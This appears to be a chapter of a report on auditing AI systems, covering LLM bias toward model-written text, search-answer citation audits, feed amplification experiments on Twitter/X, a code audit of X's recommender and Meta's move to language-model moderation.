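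GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description 87% or 88% of the time, depending on the prompt used to generate the description. Human research assistants, who did not know which descriptions GPT-4 had written, chose it only 28% of the time. For scientific papers, the gap was much smaller, at 77% for GPT-4 and 60% for the assistants, and GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. Quality is a less likely explanation for the product result, although the assistants were few and were not real shoppers. GPT-4 also chose the first product about 75% of the time. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this bias pulls the measured preference for GPT-4 descriptions towards 50%, so the actual preference may be stronger.

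The study's early version claimed in its title that models favour "their own" content, but its results fit a more general preference for model-written text. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 89% of the time, and its own over human ones only 74% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined the study's results for every pairing of writer and chooser and detected no extra preference for a model's own text. A company therefore could not expect to remove the bias by using one supplier's model to write and another's to choose. The study used models that are now several generations old, and it tested shopping and literature selection, not web search.

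### When generated pages fill the index

A small preference could grow if generated answers become web pages that the retriever later finds. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this over ten rounds in *Spiral of Silence*. In the first round, five language models answered 200 questions from each of four datasets without looking anything up, and the researchers added the answers to a collection of human-written text. In each later round, the models answered again using retrieved documents, and the researchers added those answers too.

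At first, search improved. On one set of trivia questions, the share with a correct answer somewhere in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. But by the last round, the same measure had fallen by an average of 21.4% on one dataset and 19.4% on another. Human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every dataset. Yet the models' final answers stayed about as accurate as before.

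Retrieval and generation began to fail on the same questions. In the early rounds, the top results often contained the right answer even when the model got the question wrong, so a better model, or a person who read the sources, could have found it. By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the right answer when the model was right and almost never when it was wrong. A company that tracked only the accuracy of final answers would have seen no change, even though its users could now rarely catch an error by reading the top results.

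The simulation's setup makes the fall in human-written text less striking. By the end, the models had added about 50 documents for each question, which was enough to fill the top 50 results, and the simulation added no new human-written pages.

For each of 1,000 queries, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten real web pages through Google. They then had a small, cheap model write up to 20 more in the style of a content farm, a site that mass-produces articles to attract search traffic. When the generated pages made up half of the pool, they took 68% of the top ten places when BM25 ranked the results and 76% when a language model did. When they made up two thirds of the pool, they took about 80% with either ranker. Random selection would have given them 67%, so most of the 80% reflects how many generated pages there were, and only the rest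 reflects how the rankers scored them.

Answer accuracy again barely changed, staying between 68% and 71%. The generated pages were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%) because the model had combined several sources to write each one, which partly justified their success. However, variety declined. Twenty articles that all draw on the same ten pages look like wide agreement, and a mistake in one of those pages could appear in many of the articles.

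In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added pages with deliberately false names and numbers to the pool. When these pages made up two thirds of the pool, BM25 put them in 19% of the top ten places, while the language-model ranker put them in less than 0.1%. Even with BM25, only 0.5% of citations by the model that wrote the answers were to these pages, though accuracy still fell from 68% to 66%. The answering model compensated for most of BM25's failure, which a test of BM25 alone would not have shown.

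### Audits of finished answers

These experiments let researchers see what each component did. In audits of commercial products, they see only the finished page, which is closer to what people experience but much harder to explain.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out one of the largest such audits with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major factual errors, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. According to ASIS, a BBC study from February 2025 had found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, and the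 comparable figure fell to 37% in the new study.

The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of every other assistant's. The difficulty of the news is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, so the cause probably lies in how Google built the product, but the study can't show which component is responsible. Their companion toolkit, based on more than 3,000 answers, lists an error that illustrates why this is hard to determine, the misattribution of syndicated stories. If a retriever fetches a newspaper's reprint of an agency report and the language model then credits the newspaper, the attribution is wrong even though both components worked reasonably.

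The start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches on behalf of the New York Times to test Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. The newer model may know more and rely less on the retrieved pages, or the method of attaching links may have become worse.

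Google said the study had "serious holes". According to The Decoder, its main objections are that the test questions come from a benchmark that contains errors and do not resemble ordinary searches. The benchmark's makers also chose questions that at least one model had failed, which raises the error rate. These are good reasons to doubt that 9% of all AI Overviews are wrong, but they do less to explain why support fell between two versions tested on the same benchmark.

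Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used real searches instead. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending queries, about half of them on sport, and received 7,583 AI Overviews. They split the answers into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11% of the claims. Xu and colleagues sorted the unsupported claims into three types, which offer some clues to the cause.

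| Type of failure | Share of all claims | Example | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for a music festival are on sale at a named site | Unclear |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | A crewed mission orbits the Moon, when the cited pages describe a fly-by | Mostly generation |
| Cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, when one source says 2023 | Retrieval and generation together |

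The last column is an inference from the type of failure. When a cited page contradicts the answer, the retriever has usually found the information and the language model has misreported it. When sources disagree, the retriever has returned pages that really conflict, and the language model has resolved the conflict without mentioning it in the answer. A claim that no cited page mentions could come from the model's memory or from a page it read but did not cite.

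Some of these apparent failures come from the study's method. Xu and colleagues could not read social media pages. Weather forecasts also changed before they could check them, which made weather answers look far worse than they were. If every unsupported claim in answers that cited social media were correct, the 11% would fall to about 5%.

The cited pages supported 93% of the claims in the median AI Overview, but a small group of answers again did much worse. The pages supported fewer than half of the claims in 205 Overviews and none in 64. Some of these were probably answers about the weather. The quality of the sources had little to do with whether the answers reported them accurately, so Google can't solve the problem by improving retrieval alone.

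### Health answers

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied Google's answers to health questions, where errors can do more damage. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors wrote a marking scheme for each question. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. Using an automated checker and correcting for its known tendency to be too strict, they estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a usable citation, give or take about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the answer said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

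The answers earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness under the doctors' marking schemes. They did much better on emergencies, and recommended care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time. But doctors had named specific false or dangerous claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the answers to these questions made at least one of those claims.

Xu and colleagues had found that cited pages supported almost 95% of claims in health answers. Their sample contained only 74 such answers, and trending searches are much shorter than HealthBench's questions, which average 44 words. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the answer cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked the page attached to each statement, so a statement with the wrong link would count as supported only in the first audit, provided another cited page supported it.

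The audits agree that the sources cited in AI Overviews partly differ from the results listed below them. Agnoli and colleagues found that the answer cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results, and in Xu and colleagues' data almost 30% of the cited sites appeared nowhere on the first page. Whether the cited sources are worse depends on the comparison. They were more credible than the first page as a whole but slightly less credible than its top three results. For health, they were slightly weaker than the top five on four of six quality criteria. Google spent years making its health rankings favour reliable sites, but a test of those rankings now covers only some of the sources the language model uses.

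Answers to high-risk questions were also more likely to cite no source: 17.6% cited none, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions, although the pattern weakened when Agnoli and colleagues kept only short, single questions.

Agnoli and colleagues' most useful result for tracing faults is that answers with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and answers without citations scored about the same as those with them. They offer three explanations. The web pages may be out of date or incomplete, which is a fault in the material; the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, which is a fault in generation; or it may write the answer first and look for matching links afterwards, which is a fault in how the product joins the two. The researchers say their data can't separate these explanations, because that would require running Gemini on the same questions with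 and without retrieval. Neither audit covered AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

### A wrong answer about pancreatic cancer

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that an AI Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and said following it "could be really dangerous". People with this cancer often struggle to keep their weight up, and fat is a concentrated source of calories. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident.

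Nobody outside Google can say which step failed, but each could have produced the same sentence. The step that rewrites the query might have dropped the word "cancer". The retriever might have returned pages about pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas for which doctors often recommend eating less fat. The re-ranker might have placed general advice on healthy eating above the charity's own page. In all three cases, the language model could still have summarised its sources accurately, and the answer would have passed an audit of its citations. The model might also have received the right page and not used it, in which case the audit would have caught the error.

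Two tests would help locate the fault. If the advice disappeared when the language model received only the charity's page, the fault probably lay in the earlier steps. If the advice appeared even when the model received no pages, the model had probably learned it in training. Google could run both tests in minutes, but outsiders can't, because they can't choose which pages the model reads. Repeating the search may not help them either, since the same query can produce a different answer seconds later.

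The same investigation found that a search for the normal range for liver blood tests returned "masses of numbers, little context", with no allowance for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Neither test would catch this fault so easily. Every number could have matched a cited page, and a reader with an abnormal result might still have concluded that it was normal. Agnoli and colleagues found that omissions of this general kind were the main weakness of health answers. Of the accuracy points that AI Overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for false statements.

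Google replied that it works "to make broad improvements", a phrase Tom's Guide quoted in its headline. Improving the answers about liver tests would mean getting the model to keep the qualifications in its sources, while improving the cancer advice could mean repairing any of four components. In the meantime, few readers are likely to catch such errors by opening the sources, since Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

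## Audits of working social media feeds

A social media feed has no correct version to check it against, whereas an auditor can check a generated search answer against the pages it cites. To audit a feed, the auditor has to compare it with another feed that people might have seen, and the result depends on which one the auditor chooses.

Some researchers study live feeds by measuring outcomes, such as which posts people see and what they think afterwards. This can establish that a feed favours certain posts, but it seldom identifies the component responsible. Others read the code to find out what each component does, which can identify a mechanism but not how much that mechanism affects what people see or think.

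### Measuring amplification

Amplification is the extra reach a platform's system gives some content, beyond what it would get under a baseline system. The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

Twitter made an unusually good comparison possible. When it began to rank the home feed with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these accounts with a random 4% that had the ranked feed. Their measure for a set of tweets on a given day is

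amplification = ((*R* + 1) / (4*C* + 4) − 1) × 100%,

where *R* is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the tweets, and *C* is the number in the chronological group who did. The 4 corrects for the difference in group size, and the added constants prevent division by zero. A person counts as having seen a tweet if at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. If 8,000 people in the ranked group and 1,000 in the chronological group see a party's tweets, the party's amplification is almost exactly 100%, so ranking has doubled its reach.

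Huszár and colleagues applied the measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

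However, when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party share some of their audience. Suppose that, after adjusting for group size, every politician reaches 100 people on chronological feeds and 200 on ranked ones. Each politician then has an amplification of 100%, so an audit of individual accounts would find no difference between the parties. But suppose Party A's two politicians reach the same 100 people on chronological feeds and two separate groups of 200 on ranked ones. The party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If Party B's two politicians have separate audiences on both feeds, its reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%.

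Twitter switched the whole ranking system on or off, so the experiment can't show which part of it caused the difference. People in the chronological group also still encountered algorithms through search, trending topics, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. They saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds too, which probably made the two groups more alike and led the study to underestimate the effect of ranking.

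### The problem with a chronological baseline

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lum and Lazovich call the Twitter study the best measurement of amplification on a real platform so far. But they argue that a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because it depends on whom people follow, which the platform's earlier recommendations influenced.

They demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 100 accounts. In each round, every account draws a random number from a standard normal distribution and posts it. The number represents the account's current interests, so the most relevant posts for a reader are those closest to the reader's own number. The feed sorts posts by

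distance − *b* × *I*,

where *I* is 1 for a small set of favoured accounts and 0 for the rest, and shows the posts with the lowest results. With *b* = 1, a favoured account's post at a distance of 1.5 gets 0.5 and beats an ordinary account's post at a distance of 0.8. Readers then follow each account they were shown with probability 0.05.

Lum and Lazovich measure amplification over the five rounds after the first 50. They divide the number of times the favoured accounts appear in ranked feeds by the number of times they would appear in chronological ones, so a ratio of 1 means no amplification. In one scenario, the boost *b* is 1 for the first 50 rounds and then changes. If the later boost is small, the ratio falls below 1, so accounts that still get unfair help look suppressed. Even a very large later boost barely raises the ratio above 1. In the other scenario, the boost never changes,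 and the ratio stays at about 1 however large the boost is. Without any past boost, the largest boosts would have produced a ratio of about 4.

For example, suppose a ranking boost for 10 of 100 accounts raises their share of ranked feeds from 10% to 40%. After enough rounds, those accounts also make up 40% of the accounts people follow, and therefore 40% of chronological feeds.

| Boost | Share of ranked feed | Share of chronological feed | Ratio |
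|---|---|---|---|
| In the past only | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| In the past and now | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Now only | 40% | 10% | 4 |

This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data or the follow network that later shapes its output. Twitter had a second loop through its training data. According to Huszár and colleagues, Twitter trained its ranking models on the reactions of people with ranked feeds and excluded data from the chronological group.

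Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that the simulation is much simpler than a real platform. The simulated users' interests all come from the same distribution, and they follow accounts at random from those they see, whereas real people pick accounts that interest them.

The objection is also stronger against some audits than others. If an audit compares a person's ranked feed with the same person's chronological feed, both feeds depend on the same follows, as in the simulation. Twitter's chronological group never had the ranked feed, so the ranking could not directly influence whom its members followed. Any follows that the ranked group gained through ranking count towards the measured effect, as they should. But search and account suggestions influenced both groups, so the study would miss any bias in those components.

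A chronological feed also has biases. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, note that it favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be useless. They also found people using "amplified" to mean that a platform showed something at all, or that it showed something the user hadn't asked for. They recommend stating the comparison explicitly, for example that a post reached 20% more people under one named system than under another.

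Lum and Lazovich would drop the baseline altogether. They suggest counting how many people see overtly harmful posts. For fairness, they suggest comparing the exposure of different groups directly and measuring whether readers like what they see. They argue that auditing every component for bias is insufficient because fair components can still interact to produce an unfair result.

### Experiments with real users

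Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's ranked feed using the kind of comparison most vulnerable to the objection. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each of 806 American users' ranked feeds. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

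Ranked tweets expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings normally vary. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents and made readers feel worse about the other side. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they preferred the chronological ones among political tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users and compared the values that posts express with how strongly the ranked feed amplifies those posts. They trace the mismatch between feeds and users' values to tensions in engagement, meaning behaviour such as likes and replies.

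Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person said they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Many tweets had equal ratings, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile tweets became much rarer, and people did not see more posts from their own side.

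The researchers acknowledge that ranking also influences whom people follow, which changes their chronological feeds over time. If years of ranking had already led people to follow angrier accounts, the chronological tweets would be angrier too, and the study would underestimate the total effect of ranking. The study can't show whether this happened because it captured only a single snapshot.

In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching ranking on and off.

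Switching ranking on for people who had used the chronological feed increased their use of X and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these views.

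Switching ranking on also changed whom people followed. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also compared what the two groups would have seen on a chronological feed. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks with ranking, an increase of 60%. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

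These figures imply a rise from about 15% to 24%. If an auditor examined a ranked feed in which 24% of posts came from conservative accounts, they would find amplification of 60% relative to a chronological feed from before the experiment, but none relative to one from afterwards. The problem Lum and Lazovich raised therefore matters in practice, and seven weeks may be enough to cause it. The size of the increase is uncertain, though, because only 599 people supplied their feeds at the end. It could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points.

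In the simulation's most extreme result, a constant boost became completely invisible when the ranked feed was compared with a chronological one. That result does not hold on X, where Gauthier and colleagues still found differences between the two feeds after years of ranking. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. Comparing against a chronological feed can therefore hide part of the effect without hiding all of it.

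### Whether the follows last

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people who switch off the ranked feed keep following accounts they found through it. The evidence is indirect because the researchers collected lists of followed accounts only once, at the end of the study, so they could not observe whether anyone kept an account they had followed under ranking. They compared long-term users of the ranked feed who had switched it off with others who had kept it on. Of those who had switched it off, 10.0% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 9.8% of those who had kept it on. The two groups also followed similar types of accounts overall.

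This result would be expected if people seldom unfollow accounts. They rarely have a reason to review the accounts they follow, and seven weeks is a short time to do it. A stronger test would be to collect the lists before the switch, just after it and some months later.

Lasting follows would help explain why switching ranking off changed so little. They could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones in 2020. But the people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the experiment were older and more likely to have a degree than other users. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups might still differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as personality.

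### Reading X's code

The experiments do not show why X's feed favoured conservative posts. The cause could be the retrieval step, the ranking weights, special treatment of paying subscribers or users' own reactions. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) looked for possible causes in the code. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, which found only one that involved reading source code, and that audit was not of a recommender system.

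The audit covered the older of X's two public repositories, twitter/the-algorithm, which Twitter first published in March 2023 and X last updated substantially in September 2025. It did not cover the rewritten system in the xai-org repository, which has been public since January 2026 and contains the weights used in the example of the nurse's post. The audit had begun before the new code appeared, and X's help pages still referred to the older code. The findings may not apply to today's feed.

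The older repository has about 615,000 lines, but X did not publish much of what determines a feed, including weights and instructions to language models. Bekavac and Mayer therefore used a "backwards walk", starting with the code that assembles the finished feed and tracing each decision back to the data and models behind it.

The walk has five steps. The auditor first lists the components that the platform describes as new or in use, and second, finds them in the code, starting from the finished feed. Third, the auditor checks whether the running product can reach each component, and sets aside any it can't. The auditor then traces every signal back to its source, which may lie outside the published code. Finally, the auditor classifies each component and records every missing source as a "dead-end".

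The repository still contains parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed no longer uses. These parts refer to 36 settings that the current code does not define, including 17 ranking weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported all 36 as missing from the working system if they had not checked which code was reachable.

They sorted the remaining components into four classes.

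| Class | What the public can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The method and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The method, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the scores of strangers' posts, 0.75 by default |
| III: interface only | That the system calls a model, and what it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
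| IV: opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get additional ways into feeds |

The reputation formula is 130 + 5.21 × ln(*r*), rounded and kept between 0 and 100, where *r* measures how well connected an account is in the follow network. Outsiders can calculate that *r* = 0.0001 gives a score of 82, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. They also know the default discount on strangers' posts, but not whether X used it. The August 2026 code for the newer system has the same value.

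To show how the classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer traced a reply by a paying subscriber to a reader who doesn't follow the author. The rules that drop duplicates and anything older than 48 hours are fully visible. So are the two discounts applied after ranking, one for authors the reader doesn't follow and one for replies. At their default values, they multiply the score by 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. But the model that produces the score is external, so outsiders can calculate the exact discount without knowing the score it applies to. The Grok model that labels the reply, which may lead to its removal afterwards, is also external.

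### The 13 dead-ends

The audit found 13 places where working code depends on something that X did not publish. The table groups them by subject.

| Missing material | Number | What outsiders can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models, the services behind interest-similarity scores, and the settings and data for reputation scores | 4 | How the system scores posts, and how much reputation, paid verification and Grok's labels count |
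| Grok's instructions and model, its label definitions and its topic codes | 3 | How a post gets a label, and what each label means |
| The sources of evergreen posts, evergreen videos and verification badges other than the blue one | 3 | Who or what qualifies for special treatment, and why |
| The product behind the feed's video carousel | 1 | How the system finds, filters and ranks those videos |
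| The values of 30 ranking weights, and the switches for Grok and other components | 2 | Which behaviour the system rewards, and which components run at all |

All 30 weights are zero in the public code. With those values, every post would have a base score of zero, so the real weights must come from somewhere else. X has since published the weights for its newer system, but not for the older one.

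Companies have good reasons for some of the omissions. They treat ranking methods as trade secrets, and publishing every spam threshold would help spammers. Bekavac and Mayer accept this but point out that outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified. They present the list as a guide to what researchers and regulators should ask for.

### Grok's part in the older system

The 2025 update added Grok as a source of labels. If X switches this layer on, it attaches 13 annotations to each post, including whether the post is spam, violent or low quality. Together, the annotations feed four filters (for gore, adult content, spam and violence), the ranking model and a later adjustment to the score, so a wrong label could affect a post in more than one place. The layer is off by default in the public code, and X has not published the setting it actually uses.

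The code does not define "slop", "spam" or "low quality". Grok classifies posts under these labels, and the rest of the system receives only the result. An auditor who reads the whole spam filter therefore cannot tell which posts it will remove. The 2023 release did include the training code and eight category names for an abuse classifier, although not its weights.

Publishing Grok's instructions and weights would help auditors, but might not let them reproduce a past decision, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. X's system stores the first set of labels and reuses them, so an auditor would also need those labels to find out why a post disappeared.

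One annotation labels a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that uses it. However, the system can log how many posts of each kind it served to an identified user. This logging is off by default, and the public code isn't enough to tell whether X turned it on or whether an unpublished service uses the records. The label is therefore weak evidence of political bias in ranking, but the logging raises a question about privacy.

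The 2023 code gave paying subscribers' posts fixed boosts, which are gone from the 2025 feed or remain only in code that the feed no longer runs. But the ranking model still receives each author's paid status and could have learned to favour or penalise it. An older recommendation service also places paying subscribers' posts first by default, and the published code for push notifications still calls it. If that notification code is in use, subscribers may keep an advantage in notifications, which could win them followers and so bring their posts back into the feed.

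X could measure how an author's paid status affects ranking by scoring the same posts twice and changing only that status. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the model. Still, reading the code has narrowed a vague suspicion of favouritism to one test that X could run.

Bekavac and Mayer claim only that these mechanisms exist in the published code. They can't say how often each one operates or whether X uses the default settings. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the older repository has had only two substantial updates since its first release.

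### Would one large model solve the problem?

If harm comes from the way models interact, replacing them with a single model might seem to solve the problem. X's newer system moves in this direction. xAI explains in its May 2026 documentation that one transformer learns what is relevant directly from a person's past behaviour, and that this makes the data pipelines much simpler. Other companies have similar plans. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta is working on merging language models with the recommendation systems for Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertisements.

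The change has two advantages. The older ranking model used reputation scores, similarity scores and other signals from separate systems, and a change to any of these could disrupt its predictions. A model that learns from the original record of likes and replies has fewer such dependencies. Developers also train it to predict different reactions together, so they don't have to coordinate updates to separate models for likes and replies.

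But xAI has merged only the ranking stage. Retrieval, the Grox classifiers, score adjustments and ad placement remain separate, and the May release also lists ten filters before scoring and two after selection. If Grox wrongly marks the nurse's post as spam, even a perfect estimate of how many people would like it won't keep it in the feed.

The release makes it easier to study how retrieval and ranking interact. It includes a small trained version of the model and a program that runs retrieval and then ranking, as the live system does. A researcher could check, for example, whether retrieval discards posts that the ranking model would have put first. The small model has only two layers, so the results might not match X's feed. The program also does not cover the classifiers or ad placement.

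A company could go further and train one model to do all of this. That would remove the boundaries between components, but it could make a bias harder to find. Anybody who read the 2023 code could see that it multiplied paying subscribers' scores by up to four. If a model learned the same preference from data, an auditor couldn't find it by reading the code and would have to run the model or experiment on the feed.

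The feedback loop would also remain, because people would still choose whom to follow from what the model showed them. Lum and Lazovich's simulation has one ranking rule and no separate classifiers, filters or advertisements, yet after 50 rounds the favoured accounts looked suppressed.

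## Enforcement errors on Meta's platforms in 2026

When a platform wrongly closes an account, outsiders learn of a specific harm and can ask the company what caused it, which audits of feeds seldom allow. But usually only the company has the records that could confirm its explanation. Several such cases in 2026 involved Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and happened while it was moving moderation work from human reviewers to large language models.

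### The move to language models

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently beat its current methods, and rely less on outside contractors. Experts would still make the most complex and consequential decisions. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped the theft of an account by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A reviewer would have thought each of these harmless in isolation, so separate checks would have missed the theft. However, someone who updates their account on holiday could produce the same pattern.

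*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June. Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Axios, also puts the current share at half. Descriptions of the goal vary. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) applies it to specific content formats and includes the review of advertisements, while Hutchinson's headline applies it to staff. Automating 90% of reviews in a few categories could leave many reviewers employed.

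Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Lowering the threshold for flagging content catches more violations but normally causes more mistakes too, so a system that improves on both probably classifies content more accurately. However, the figures come from Meta's own tests and don't include the human reviewers' error rate. A 13% reduction could take the error rate from 10% to 8.7%, or from 1% to 0.87%.

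### Fewer errors on average

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement in which Meta described the 13% as an average. An average can improve while errors become more common for some people. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, and the model that replaces them gets 8% wrong in widely used languages and 15% wrong in the rest.

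| Language of the content | Decisions | Errors by reviewers | Errors by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used | 90,000 | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| Less used | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

A model could make 13% fewer errors overall and still make 50% more for people who write in less used languages. These numbers are invented, but Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure does not measure their accuracy in each language. Meta's test results suggest that performance varies widely between categories. If the average includes sexual solicitation and errors there fell by 60%, then errors in the other categories combined fell by less than 13%, and in some they may have risen.

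The number of errors also depends on the number of decisions. Automated review is cheap, so a platform can afford to check more content, and 15% more decisions would cancel out a 13% cut in the error rate. A deleted joke and a deleted business also each count as one error. If the model's 8,700 errors included 300 wrongly closed accounts and the reviewers' 10,000 included only 100, many people would reasonably prefer the reviewers.

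A single model may also make the same error many times at once. It may misread a new slang term on every post until somebody corrects it, whereas thousands of reviewers will misread the term at different times and in different ways. But the company can correct the model's error everywhere at once, which it can't do with reviewers.

Finally, Meta's comparison of language models with people who judge content leaves out the systems in the pipeline that look for bots, translate comments or generate images. The disputes of October 2026 were largely about those kinds of systems.

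### Closed accounts and automated appeals

In March, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. The accounts had nearly a million followers, and she and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business from Portugal. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which retells the case from a July New York Times report, describes the appeal as automated.

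One component flagged the accounts and another decided the appeal. If only the first had made a mistake, the Hansons would have had an anxious week but kept their business. Mistakes by the second affect only people whose accounts have been flagged. The Hansons lost their business because both components were wrong and the rules allowed no further review. As the earlier calculation on correlated errors showed, an appeal offers little protection if the two components tend to misjudge the same accounts. Only Meta has the data to find out whether they do.

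Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company's older tools had closed all five accounts the Times asked about. This is plausible for the Hansons, since Meta announced the wider use of its new systems that same month. If Roberts is right, the five closures are not evidence against the new language models, but they are still evidence about the pipeline, which included the older tools. His answer, as Constantin reports it, does not explain why an appeal failed.

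Sources also differ on who decides appeals. Constantin writes that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to handle them. In its announcement, however, Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, and gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example. It did not explicitly promise that a person would read each appeal. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

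Another case probably began with a security failure. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier was right about the posts, and testing it would not have revealed the failures, which were in the security checks that let the hackers in and the rule that punished the owner. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

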